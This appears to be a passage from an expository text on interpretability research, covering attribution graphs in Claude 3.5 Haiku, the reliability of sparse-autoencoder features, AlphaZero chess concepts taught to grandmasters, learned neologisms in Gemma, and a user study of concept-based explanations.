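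The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The "gender" column gives how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 per cent is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
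| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. The comparison with neurons in the fourth row unfairly favours the neurons, because the researchers found almost none of them readable enough to judge by hand and chose them using the balanced test data instead. Choosing 55 features the same way gave the same overall accuracy as human judgement but lower accuracy for the worst group, at 62.9 per cent.

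This is good evidence that people can use learned features, but the task was favourable. The researchers judged the features themselves, knowing that gender was the unwanted signal, and had only to decide whether each feature was relevant, which is easier than saying exactly what it means. A simpler method, which classifies biographies by their similarity to a list of concepts, reached 83.3 per cent.

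### Tracing a prompt about Dallas

To follow a single answer through a much larger model, Anthropic's researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024 that is now far behind the best. In such a model, attention layers move information from one word to another, and layers of neurons process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with features trained to reproduce the neurons' output. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can help reproduce the output of the neurons at that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains of features readers have to follow.

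The features reproduce the original model imperfectly, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms to make up the difference. They also keep the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original model. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original. Because this match is built in, it is not evidence that the two compute the output in the same way.

The result for one prompt is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. An arrow's strength is the source's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target.

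In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

The full graph is too big to read, so a program prunes it by each node's influence on the answer, summed over every path from the node to the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" gets 50 per cent of its input from Texas features, 30 per cent from the word "capital" and 20 per cent directly from "Dallas". The Texas features get 80 per cent of their input from "Dallas" and 20 per cent from an error term. The influence of "Dallas" is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and that of the error term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Words in the prompt therefore account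 for 90 per cent of the influence on the answer, and the error term, which is unexplained, accounts for the rest. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. This usually removes nine tenths of the nodes and leaves only about one in 500 arrows.

The researchers then grouped the remaining features by hand. In another prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered, so they treated the three as one. They tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. For the Dallas prompt, the groups formed a simple diagram in which "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". The diagram also included a shortcut, so the model appeared to use both reasoning and association.

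To check the diagram, the researchers intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model output something other than a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

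The last test is the most convincing, because a model that went straight from Dallas to Austin should not output "Sacramento". The effects on the final answer are more informative than some of the other results, because when one feature feeds directly into another, changing the first will almost always change the second as predicted, at least with attention held fixed.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as successes, but say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In one failure, the model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that it chose "B" because of a feature for text that follows "(b)", but not how it determined that the date beside it was right. The model made that choice through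 attention, which the method held fixed. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs. In another failure, the model refused a prompt in scrambled spelling that asked for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why it had refused.

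### The size of the explanation

The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. A person naming one a minute without a break would need 57 years to name them all. On average, about 235 are active at each word or piece of a word, so even the Dallas prompt activates more than 2,000. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows between them. After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that understanding a circuit takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

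The reader can ask for a smaller graph, but it will be less complete. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for a prompt about an acronym to four sizes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from words and features still in the graph, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the answer.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
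| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams that most people see are simpler still. They leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem", so the researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams account for. Marks and colleagues also simplified their circuit for verbs separated from their subjects by a clause. They cut it to 86 nodes so that it was small enough to annotate, and it then accounted for only 21 per cent of the model's performance.

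A graph can also be wrong about the original model. The largest substitute for an 18-layer research model, running without error terms, predicted the same next word as the original on only half of a set of test texts. In tests on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off, which is respectable for short chains. But when the researchers changed activations in both the substitute and the original, the differences between them grew over the following layers.

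Some of the complexity comes from features that are too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the total number grew. The reader wants one general concept, but the method provides many narrow features that someone has to group by hand. A good grouping makes the explanation readable without losing much, but it depends on the researcher's judgement, which the features were supposed to replace.

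An explanation of this kind is therefore hardly more readable than the model unless it leaves a lot out. Whether the omissions are acceptable depends on the question. Even with many nodes missing, the Dallas diagram is a good way to tell whether the model used the state, but a poor way to tell whether anything else influenced the model.

### Do features behave as their labels suggest?

A label such as "harmful requests" suggests that the feature is active on all harmful requests, but the label is written from examples on which the feature was active, which don't show whether it is inactive on other harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 examples for each feature, without any label, and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of these texts on which it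 is active.

Most features did well. Of 1,347 features with excellent interpretability scores, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor writing did not cause these failures, because people rated 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83 per cent of the genuine examples. But the researchers had first removed features that were rare or that stopped responding when their examples were shortened, which left only 2,061 out of 10,000, so it is unknown how the other four fifths would have done.

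Larger autoencoders had lower sensitivity on average. One known cause is that a specific feature can replace a general one. When an "algebra" feature is active, a "maths" feature may stay inactive, because activating both would increase the sparsity penalty. A user who sees that "maths" is inactive could wrongly conclude that the model isn't treating the text as mathematics.

Even a feature with a perfect label may not affect the model's answer. Researchers often choose features by scoring how closely their activity is associated with some behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared such scores with the effects of interventions in four language models. For example, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed that probability, but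 switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so the 23rd feature had been making the right answer less likely.

TCAV gave a misleading result about the coloured bars for the same reason. Suppose two activations always have the same value in ordinary texts, but only the second affects the output. A score based on the first will track the output perfectly, although changing the first alone does nothing. Guo and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from activations and outputs on ordinary texts can, in general, determine the effect of an intervention.

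They also tested how well different measures predicted whether switching a feature off would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Gradients got the direction right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Predictions from a line fitted to the feature's activity at the last word got it right in only 17 to 35 per cent. Those scores are below 50 per cent partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and this method predicts no change for any feature that is active only at earlier words. But gradients describe the effects of small changes, and when the researchers pushed features to five times their usual maximum, the gradient predictions were badly off for most of them. Marks and colleagues had chosen their features with gradients, which may be one reason removing those features worked.

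Circuits and diagrams combine many features, so it also matters whether the features' separate effects add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features for each prompt and removed hundreds of different subsets of them. They estimated each feature's effect from some of the results, then added these effects together to predict the results for other subsets. Across 18 combinations of models and tasks, the predicted and actual results had an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including an effect for each pair of features raised this to 0.996.

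The features also did better than random mixtures of themselves in all 18 cases. For one model's choice of verbs, adding up the features' individual effects left 2 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 12 per cent for the mixtures. This is direct evidence that learned features are better explanatory variables than arbitrary ones, at least for simple additive explanations.

The results were much worse when the researchers added features instead of removing ones that were already active. They added combinations of 16 published features to Llama 3.1 while it answered exam questions. The rank correlation was 0.587 with single effects and 0.779 with pairs. But pairs make the explanation harder to read, because 16 features have 16 separate effects but 120 possible pairs, which is too many to keep in mind.

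### Would another run find the same features?

If the features were the model's own variables, a second autoencoder should find them again. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of text and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They counted two features as matching only if both responded to nearly the same activations and added nearly the same direction. For one type of autoencoder on a Gemma 2 model, only 2 per cent of the features matched after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million.

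The smaller runs still reproduced the model's behaviour almost as well as the large one, and their automatic labels often scored just as high or higher. A high label score is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same feature. Two teams could explain the same model with well-labelled sets of features that mostly don't match.

This comparison varies the amount of data, so it doesn't show how closely two full-sized runs would agree. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learned substantially different features if they started from different random numbers. Other studies they cite found that the features that change from run to run contribute little to reproducing the activations and tend to lie in small groups of directions that do recur. A claim about a whole group, such as "Texas", may therefore hold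 up better than a claim about feature 14,052. Researchers could check this by repeating an analysis with a second set of features, though training one takes a lot of computing and someone would have to read the new graph.

Another response is to avoid using an autoencoder. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) starts with models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections to explain. Like a concept bottleneck, this helps with new models but not existing ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the neurons of ordinary models instead. If small circuits of neurons are enough, there are no error terms, and researchers no longer need to check whether another run would find the same variables.

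That seems to contradict Marks and colleagues, who needed about 1,500 neurons, but they counted every number in an activation vector as a neuron, including numbers that didn't come from a function applied to each neuron separately. Earlier results on image networks suggest that such numbers are especially hard to interpret. Even if neurons give small circuits, people would still have to work out what each neuron means.

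The original method has become easier to use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for models with public weights, and a website where people can explore the graphs.

### Editing with a partial explanation

Researchers who use these methods can reply that an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Marks and colleagues largely removed a classifier's dependence on gender even though their autoencoders missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation in the activations. Swapping Texas for California worked even though most of the graph was gone. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme before it starts the line. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the likely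 last word of the next line, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

These edits are better evidence than the false matches between models and algorithms such as school addition. Researchers trained the alignment map in those cases to make the interventions succeed, so success proved little. The features used in these edits were trained only to reproduce activity inside the model, not to turn Austin into Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

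Ameisen and colleagues had some freedom in choosing the interventions. They typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also usually had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero often changed too little. This suggests that other parts of the model carry some of the same information. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the Texas features influence the answer, but not that the answer depends on those features alone.

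An edit can also fix a fault in the tested cases but leave it in others. Marks and colleagues removed gender from their classifier without balanced data, but they needed such data to check that the removal had worked. A company without it could delete 55 suspicious features in the same way and still not know whether its classifier treats male nurses fairly.

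## Chess concepts that people lacked, and new words for machine concepts

A verbal label for a learned feature can use only words that people already have. Those words may not be enough to describe a system that outperforms every person, since part of its advantage could come from ideas nobody has had yet. In a study of one such system, a chess program, grandmasters tried to learn the program's concepts from examples. Other researchers have taught language models new words and then asked the models what those words mean.

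### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that AlphaZero's activations still accurately predict many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They count any unit of knowledge as a concept if a vector in the network can represent it, even if it means nothing to people yet.

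AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line AlphaZero chose with one it explored and rejected. If there was a reason for the choice, something in the activations should separate the two lines.

Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the rejected one. The researchers looked for a vector v such that

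v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Of all the vectors that meet this condition, they took the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most entries at zero. A vector of all zeros would also meet the condition as stated, so a usable version has to require some margin. In an invented example, a layer has three neurons. The chosen line produces the activations (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 2), and the rejected line produces (2, 1, 1) and then (4, 2, 3). Only the second neuron is more active in the chosen line at both steps, so v has a single non-zero entry, for that neuron.

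For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branch off after a move or two, to narrow down the possible vectors.

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they used positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. They searched for vectors in two late layers, where AlphaZero's own games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games.

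### Removing what is useless or already known

Because one of these layers has 16,384 neurons, many different vectors can separate a few lines of play, and most of them will be meaningless. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each candidate vector helped another network learn. They collected more positions in which the vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. Then they took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of these positions, and trained it to imitate the final version's moves on some of them.

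A useful concept should help this student with positions it has not seen, and help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. After 50 passes over a small set of examples of a concept that survived, the student could play such positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of self-play training.

The next filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from k typical directions in the activations that human games produce, and again from k typical directions for AlphaZero's games:

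novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every value of k they tried. This removed a further 27.1 per cent, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

The novelty score depends on what people play, not directly on what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky with little time on the clock. Schut and colleagues also point out that people play to beat a particular opponent, while AlphaZero learned to play the best move.

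The filters are good evidence that the new vectors pick out positions worth studying together, but they don't show that the vectors cause AlphaZero's moves. A vector can separate chosen lines from rejected ones without AlphaZero using it to choose between them, just as a high TCAV score for colour did not show that a network used colour. A direct test would be to push the activations along the vector and check whether the program's move changes. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, preprint) reports this test only for themes that chess players already know.

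### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title took part. They first looked for the best move in a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or final test, and the players were not told which puzzles shared a concept. Each player worked on three or four concepts that no other player saw, with about four puzzles per concept in each test.

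| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published change for the fourth player is 6 points, which is what one gets by dividing by 16 both times.)

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

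The study had only four players. If the lessons had done nothing and each player had been equally likely to go up or down, all four would still have gone up one time in 16. Schut and colleagues also report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But that standard error is too small for whole-number changes that average 0.85 and include eight rises, three ties and two falls. Treating the 13 concepts as independent results gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that firm conclusions would need a larger one.

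Schut and colleagues describe no control group for the grandmasters either, which is odd because their test on networks had one. They could have had some grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Each player was taught different concepts, so they could also have tested players on concepts they had not studied. Without such a comparison, the improvement may have come from practice, or from noticing that the natural-looking move in these puzzles tends to be wrong. The researchers raise the second possibility but think it less likely with players this strong, who look for unobvious moves all the time.

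That is plausible, but people seem to learn from superhuman play in general. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that human Go players improved after the matches of AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, although nobody had extracted concepts for them.

### Does a better score mean that the player understood?

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the square e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear only later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better because the pawn's move to h6 has exposed Black's king, and it would lose if the pawn had not moved.

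In a second, different-looking puzzle for this concept, White plays a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called this plan useful but "not natural". They solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

The researchers describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the position of one's own pieces. They admit that this description may not capture the concept, and that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also measured how the concept relates to ones that already have names, and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, but a reader couldn't work out from either link when to play the bishop to g5.

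The players therefore learned something that carried over to new positions, but their higher scores don't show that they learned the concept AlphaZero's vector represents. They could instead have become more willing to sacrifice material or to switch play from one side of the board to the other, which Schut and colleagues name as differences between AlphaZero's play and people's. A stricter test would use pairs of positions that look alike but differ in the one feature that makes the plan work, such as whether Black can be provoked into moving the h-pawn. A player who understands the concept should choose the plan in one position and avoid it in the other. Asking players to sort unseen puzzles by concept would also help.

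### The case for new words

The grandmasters learned the machine's chess concepts without names for them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need such names. Been Kim also worked on TCAV and the chess study. The three researchers treat understanding AI as a problem of communication between people and machines that divide up the world differently. People solve such problems among themselves by coining words, such as "doomscrolling", so they propose doing the same for machine concepts and for human concepts that machines fail to grasp.

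A new word survives only if it has a useful level of detail. People would rarely need a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost nothing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim see the same two extremes in research on neural networks, where some work describes every neuron and other work tests only outputs.

They also hope that unfamiliar words will make researchers more careful. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Readers may assume from the name that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment. A new name would remind them that it might differ from that idea in ways nobody has checked.

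Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that machine concepts need new words because long descriptions are hard to use. They accept that ordinary words may be able to describe any machine concept at enough length. People who had no word for "house", for example, could still explain what they meant each time, but they could not easily form "houseboat" and "courthouse".

### Training a word into a frozen model

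A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector called an embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one new embedding to Gemma 3, a small Google model with four billion weights, and kept the model's original weights fixed. The new embedding started as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, "accurate" or "single".

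For each concept, the researchers used 2,100 training examples. An example consists of a question, the request "Give me a ~ answer" with the new word in place of the dash, an answer that shows the concept, and an ordinary answer that doesn't. Let r⁺ be the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the probability of the first answer, and r⁻ the same for the ordinary one. Training adjusts the new embedding to minimise

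loss = −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)) − log σ(βr⁺)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term falls when the desired answer becomes more probable relative to the ordinary one, and the second falls when the desired answer's own probability rises.

Because the rest of the model stays the same, any change in its behaviour comes from the word in the prompt. Hewitt and colleagues measured this change on 100 new questions as the share of a gap that the word closes:

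gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of the training answers − ordinary score)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the concept "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of this gap, which implies answers of about two sentences. The table also shows how well the model's own descriptions of each word worked in place of the word.

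| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

New words also worked for four of five narrower concepts, such as references to islands, and did about as well there as an explicit instruction. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5 per cent of the gap, compared with 94.8 per cent for a plain English instruction. Their word for answers suited to children closed 69.2 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent for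 the instruction. A new word may therefore add little when people can already express the idea in ordinary language.

The advantage of a new word should be that it can be combined with other words, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Park and colleagues used both of their new words in one prompt, the answers stayed fairly short but closed only 23.4 per cent of the gap in suitability for children. In Gemma, pairs of new words closed 52 per cent of the gap on average, and 76 per cent after training with more varied phrasings.

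### Asking the model what its word means

Gemma had learned each word only from examples of its use, never from a definition. Hewitt and colleagues still asked it for synonyms and for descriptions of its own answers. When asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such answers were "like a digital shrug". To get a fuller description, the researchers asked Gemma 12 questions, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into one instruction.

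A model can easily make up a description of itself, so the researchers tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. If the description captures what the word does, it should change the model's answers the same way the word does. On average, the long descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap, compared with 92 per cent for the words themselves and 25 per cent for the first synonym the model offered.

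The check can pass a description that most people would reject. The training answers for "wrong" were factually incorrect replies, but the description was an instruction to give random words or strings of characters, cut answers short, or refuse. A reader of that description would expect gibberish rather than confident mistakes. Both count as wrong in the scoring, however, and the replies it produced closed 127 per cent of the gap.

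Some descriptions may also be based on the model's observed behavior rather than on its reports about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini included frequent use of "like" in the instruction because the word occurred so often in Gemma's replies. The synonyms also seem to describe the word that training started from better than they describe the concept. For frequent use of "like", which started from "single", the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself. For short answers, which started from "accurate", it gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

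In an informal test, Gemma wrongly described the new word for single-sentence answers as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "lack" among its synonyms. Yet adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never learned the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Asking Gemma for a "record" answer left the length unchanged, so not every odd request has this effect.

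Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the right effect on models but seems to people unrelated to the concept. It is a small example of a faithful explanation that isn't understandable. Someone who read that the new word means "lack" would not guess that it produces short answers, even though "lack" works in its place. Park and colleagues found that their model invented words for its child-friendly style, including "Mutexpoitary". They suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word.

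### Are there concepts that people can't understand?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a machine concept alien if it matters to the model's computation but nobody can translate it into human terms. If models depend heavily on alien concepts, much of the research on explaining them will fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that models don't depend heavily on them, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of systems of the relevant kind, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

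The principle applies to systems that contain implicit explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think networks contain them when they generalise, meaning they perform well on new cases. A network can generalise only by picking up regularities, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. Under the principle, people can also take as much time as they need and use good explanations, notes and other tools. The principle is based on the idea that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Similarly, people might be able to understand any intelligence of the same "explanatory complexity class".

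Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and they leave the complexity class for others to define. Until someone defines it, people could always explain a concept that nobody understands by saying that the system falls outside the class. A short description also may not be an understandable one. As they note, a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

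Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the distance between human and machine concepts to grow as machines surpass people. They argue against the view that larger models will converge on human concepts, pointing out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, for reasons that people can't follow. Some evidence of this distance comes from chess. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 per cent. The researchers describe this as a drift towards "alien representations". It could also mean that the deeper layers drop information that is no longer needed once the move is nearly settled.

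The two positions conflict less than they seem to. People might be able to understand every machine concept with enough time and help, even if most have no short translation. For a loan applicant or a radiologist, the lack of a short translation matters more, because they can't use a description that takes a year to absorb.

The chess study gives the optimists some support. If the grandmasters' gains are real, people can learn ideas that are missing from human games, even without words. But the study can't show that people could learn most of what AlphaZero has learned. The researchers discarded more than 98 per cent of their candidates, taught the rest to some of the world's best players, and still saw no gain on five of 13 concepts. The discarded vectors may have been noise, familiar ideas or concepts too hard for the student network. Nobody measured how much of AlphaZero's strength the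 surviving concepts account for.

The experiments with new words bear less directly on the question, because the researchers had written short English definitions of all seven concepts before training. The model's descriptions recovered much of those definitions. The word closest to a machine's own concept was one for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when the prompt contained that word, against 28 per cent when it contained five examples instead. This shows that a new word can control something people have no ready description for, but the plug-in tests covered only the seven simple concepts. A harder test would train a word on a feature that nobody has managed to label, ask the model to describe the word, and see whether people who read the description can predict its effect.

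## What people can do with concept explanations

Whether an explanation is understandable depends on its readers, so researchers have to test it on them. Few of those behind the methods described so far did. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested explanations of an image classifier on 125 people. They also found that the explanations depended heavily on a choice made in producing them, one that users rarely hear about.

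### One classifier and two sets of pictures

The classifier sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. Explaining it in words requires pictures in which people have marked the objects. The researchers used two collections of these, ADE20k with 19,733 pictures and Pascal with 10,103. They ran the classifier on each collection and fitted a formula that predicts the classifier's answer from the marked objects, with a penalty that keeps the number of objects in the formula small. The table shows the objects with the largest weights for four scenes.

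| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

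Both columns describe the same classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the difference comes from what the pictures contain. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal pictures but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k pictures. An explanation is also limited to the objects that somebody has labelled.

Other methods were just as sensitive. Network Dissection gave very different names to 60 of the 123 neurons the researchers compared, including one labelled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. For TCAV, they learned a direction for each of 32 concepts from both collections. Each direction recognised its concept well in its own collection, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Identical directions would score 1, and unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would score close to 0.

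Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures that resemble the ones the classifier learned from. That should help, but the formula would still describe which objects tend to appear in pictures that get a given answer. Pasting a dog into photographs of cornfields would be more informative, because it would show whether the dog changes the classifier's answer, regardless of which collection of pictures gave us the idea to test dogs.

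### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network recognises the fittings first and infers the room from them. To see whether this was plausible, the researchers compared how well networks learn the concepts and the scenes. They used normalised average precision, which is high when a detector reliably ranks pictures containing a thing above pictures without it, and which adjusts for how common the thing is.

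"Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, and all five main concepts in its explanation scored lower: toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1 and screen door 9.6. Each of the ten scenes that the researchers picked at random had at least one concept in its explanation that scored lower than the scene itself. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. The gap was wider in the bird data that Koh and colleagues used for their bottleneck models, with 2.3 per cent for the attributes and 65.9 per cent for the species.

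Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the answer. If a network can barely detect showers, it is indeed unlikely to recognise bathrooms by them. But the comparison favours the scenes. Their scores come from a network trained to recognise scenes, while the concepts had to make do with a simple linear classifier on top of a network trained for a different task. (Switching to a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, though the classifier on top was still linear.)

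A network may also respond to part of what people call a shower, such as a glass screen, without recognizing showers in general. "Shower" would then be a poor name for something that does affect the answer. So I would read a low score as a warning that the word may be a poor fit, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong.

### How many concepts can people use?

The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and most knew little about machine learning. Each participant saw ten photographs and had to work out which of four possible scenes the classifier had chosen for each one.

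The explanations were lists of concepts with points attached. In the paper's example for "bedroom", a bed adds 4.2 points, a windowpane 0.8 and a cushion 0.4, while a sofa subtracts 1.3. A picture with a bed, a windowpane and a cushion therefore gets 5.4 points from these concepts. Participants marked every concept on the list as present or absent, and the screen showed the resulting score for each scene. Three groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of a list.

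| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

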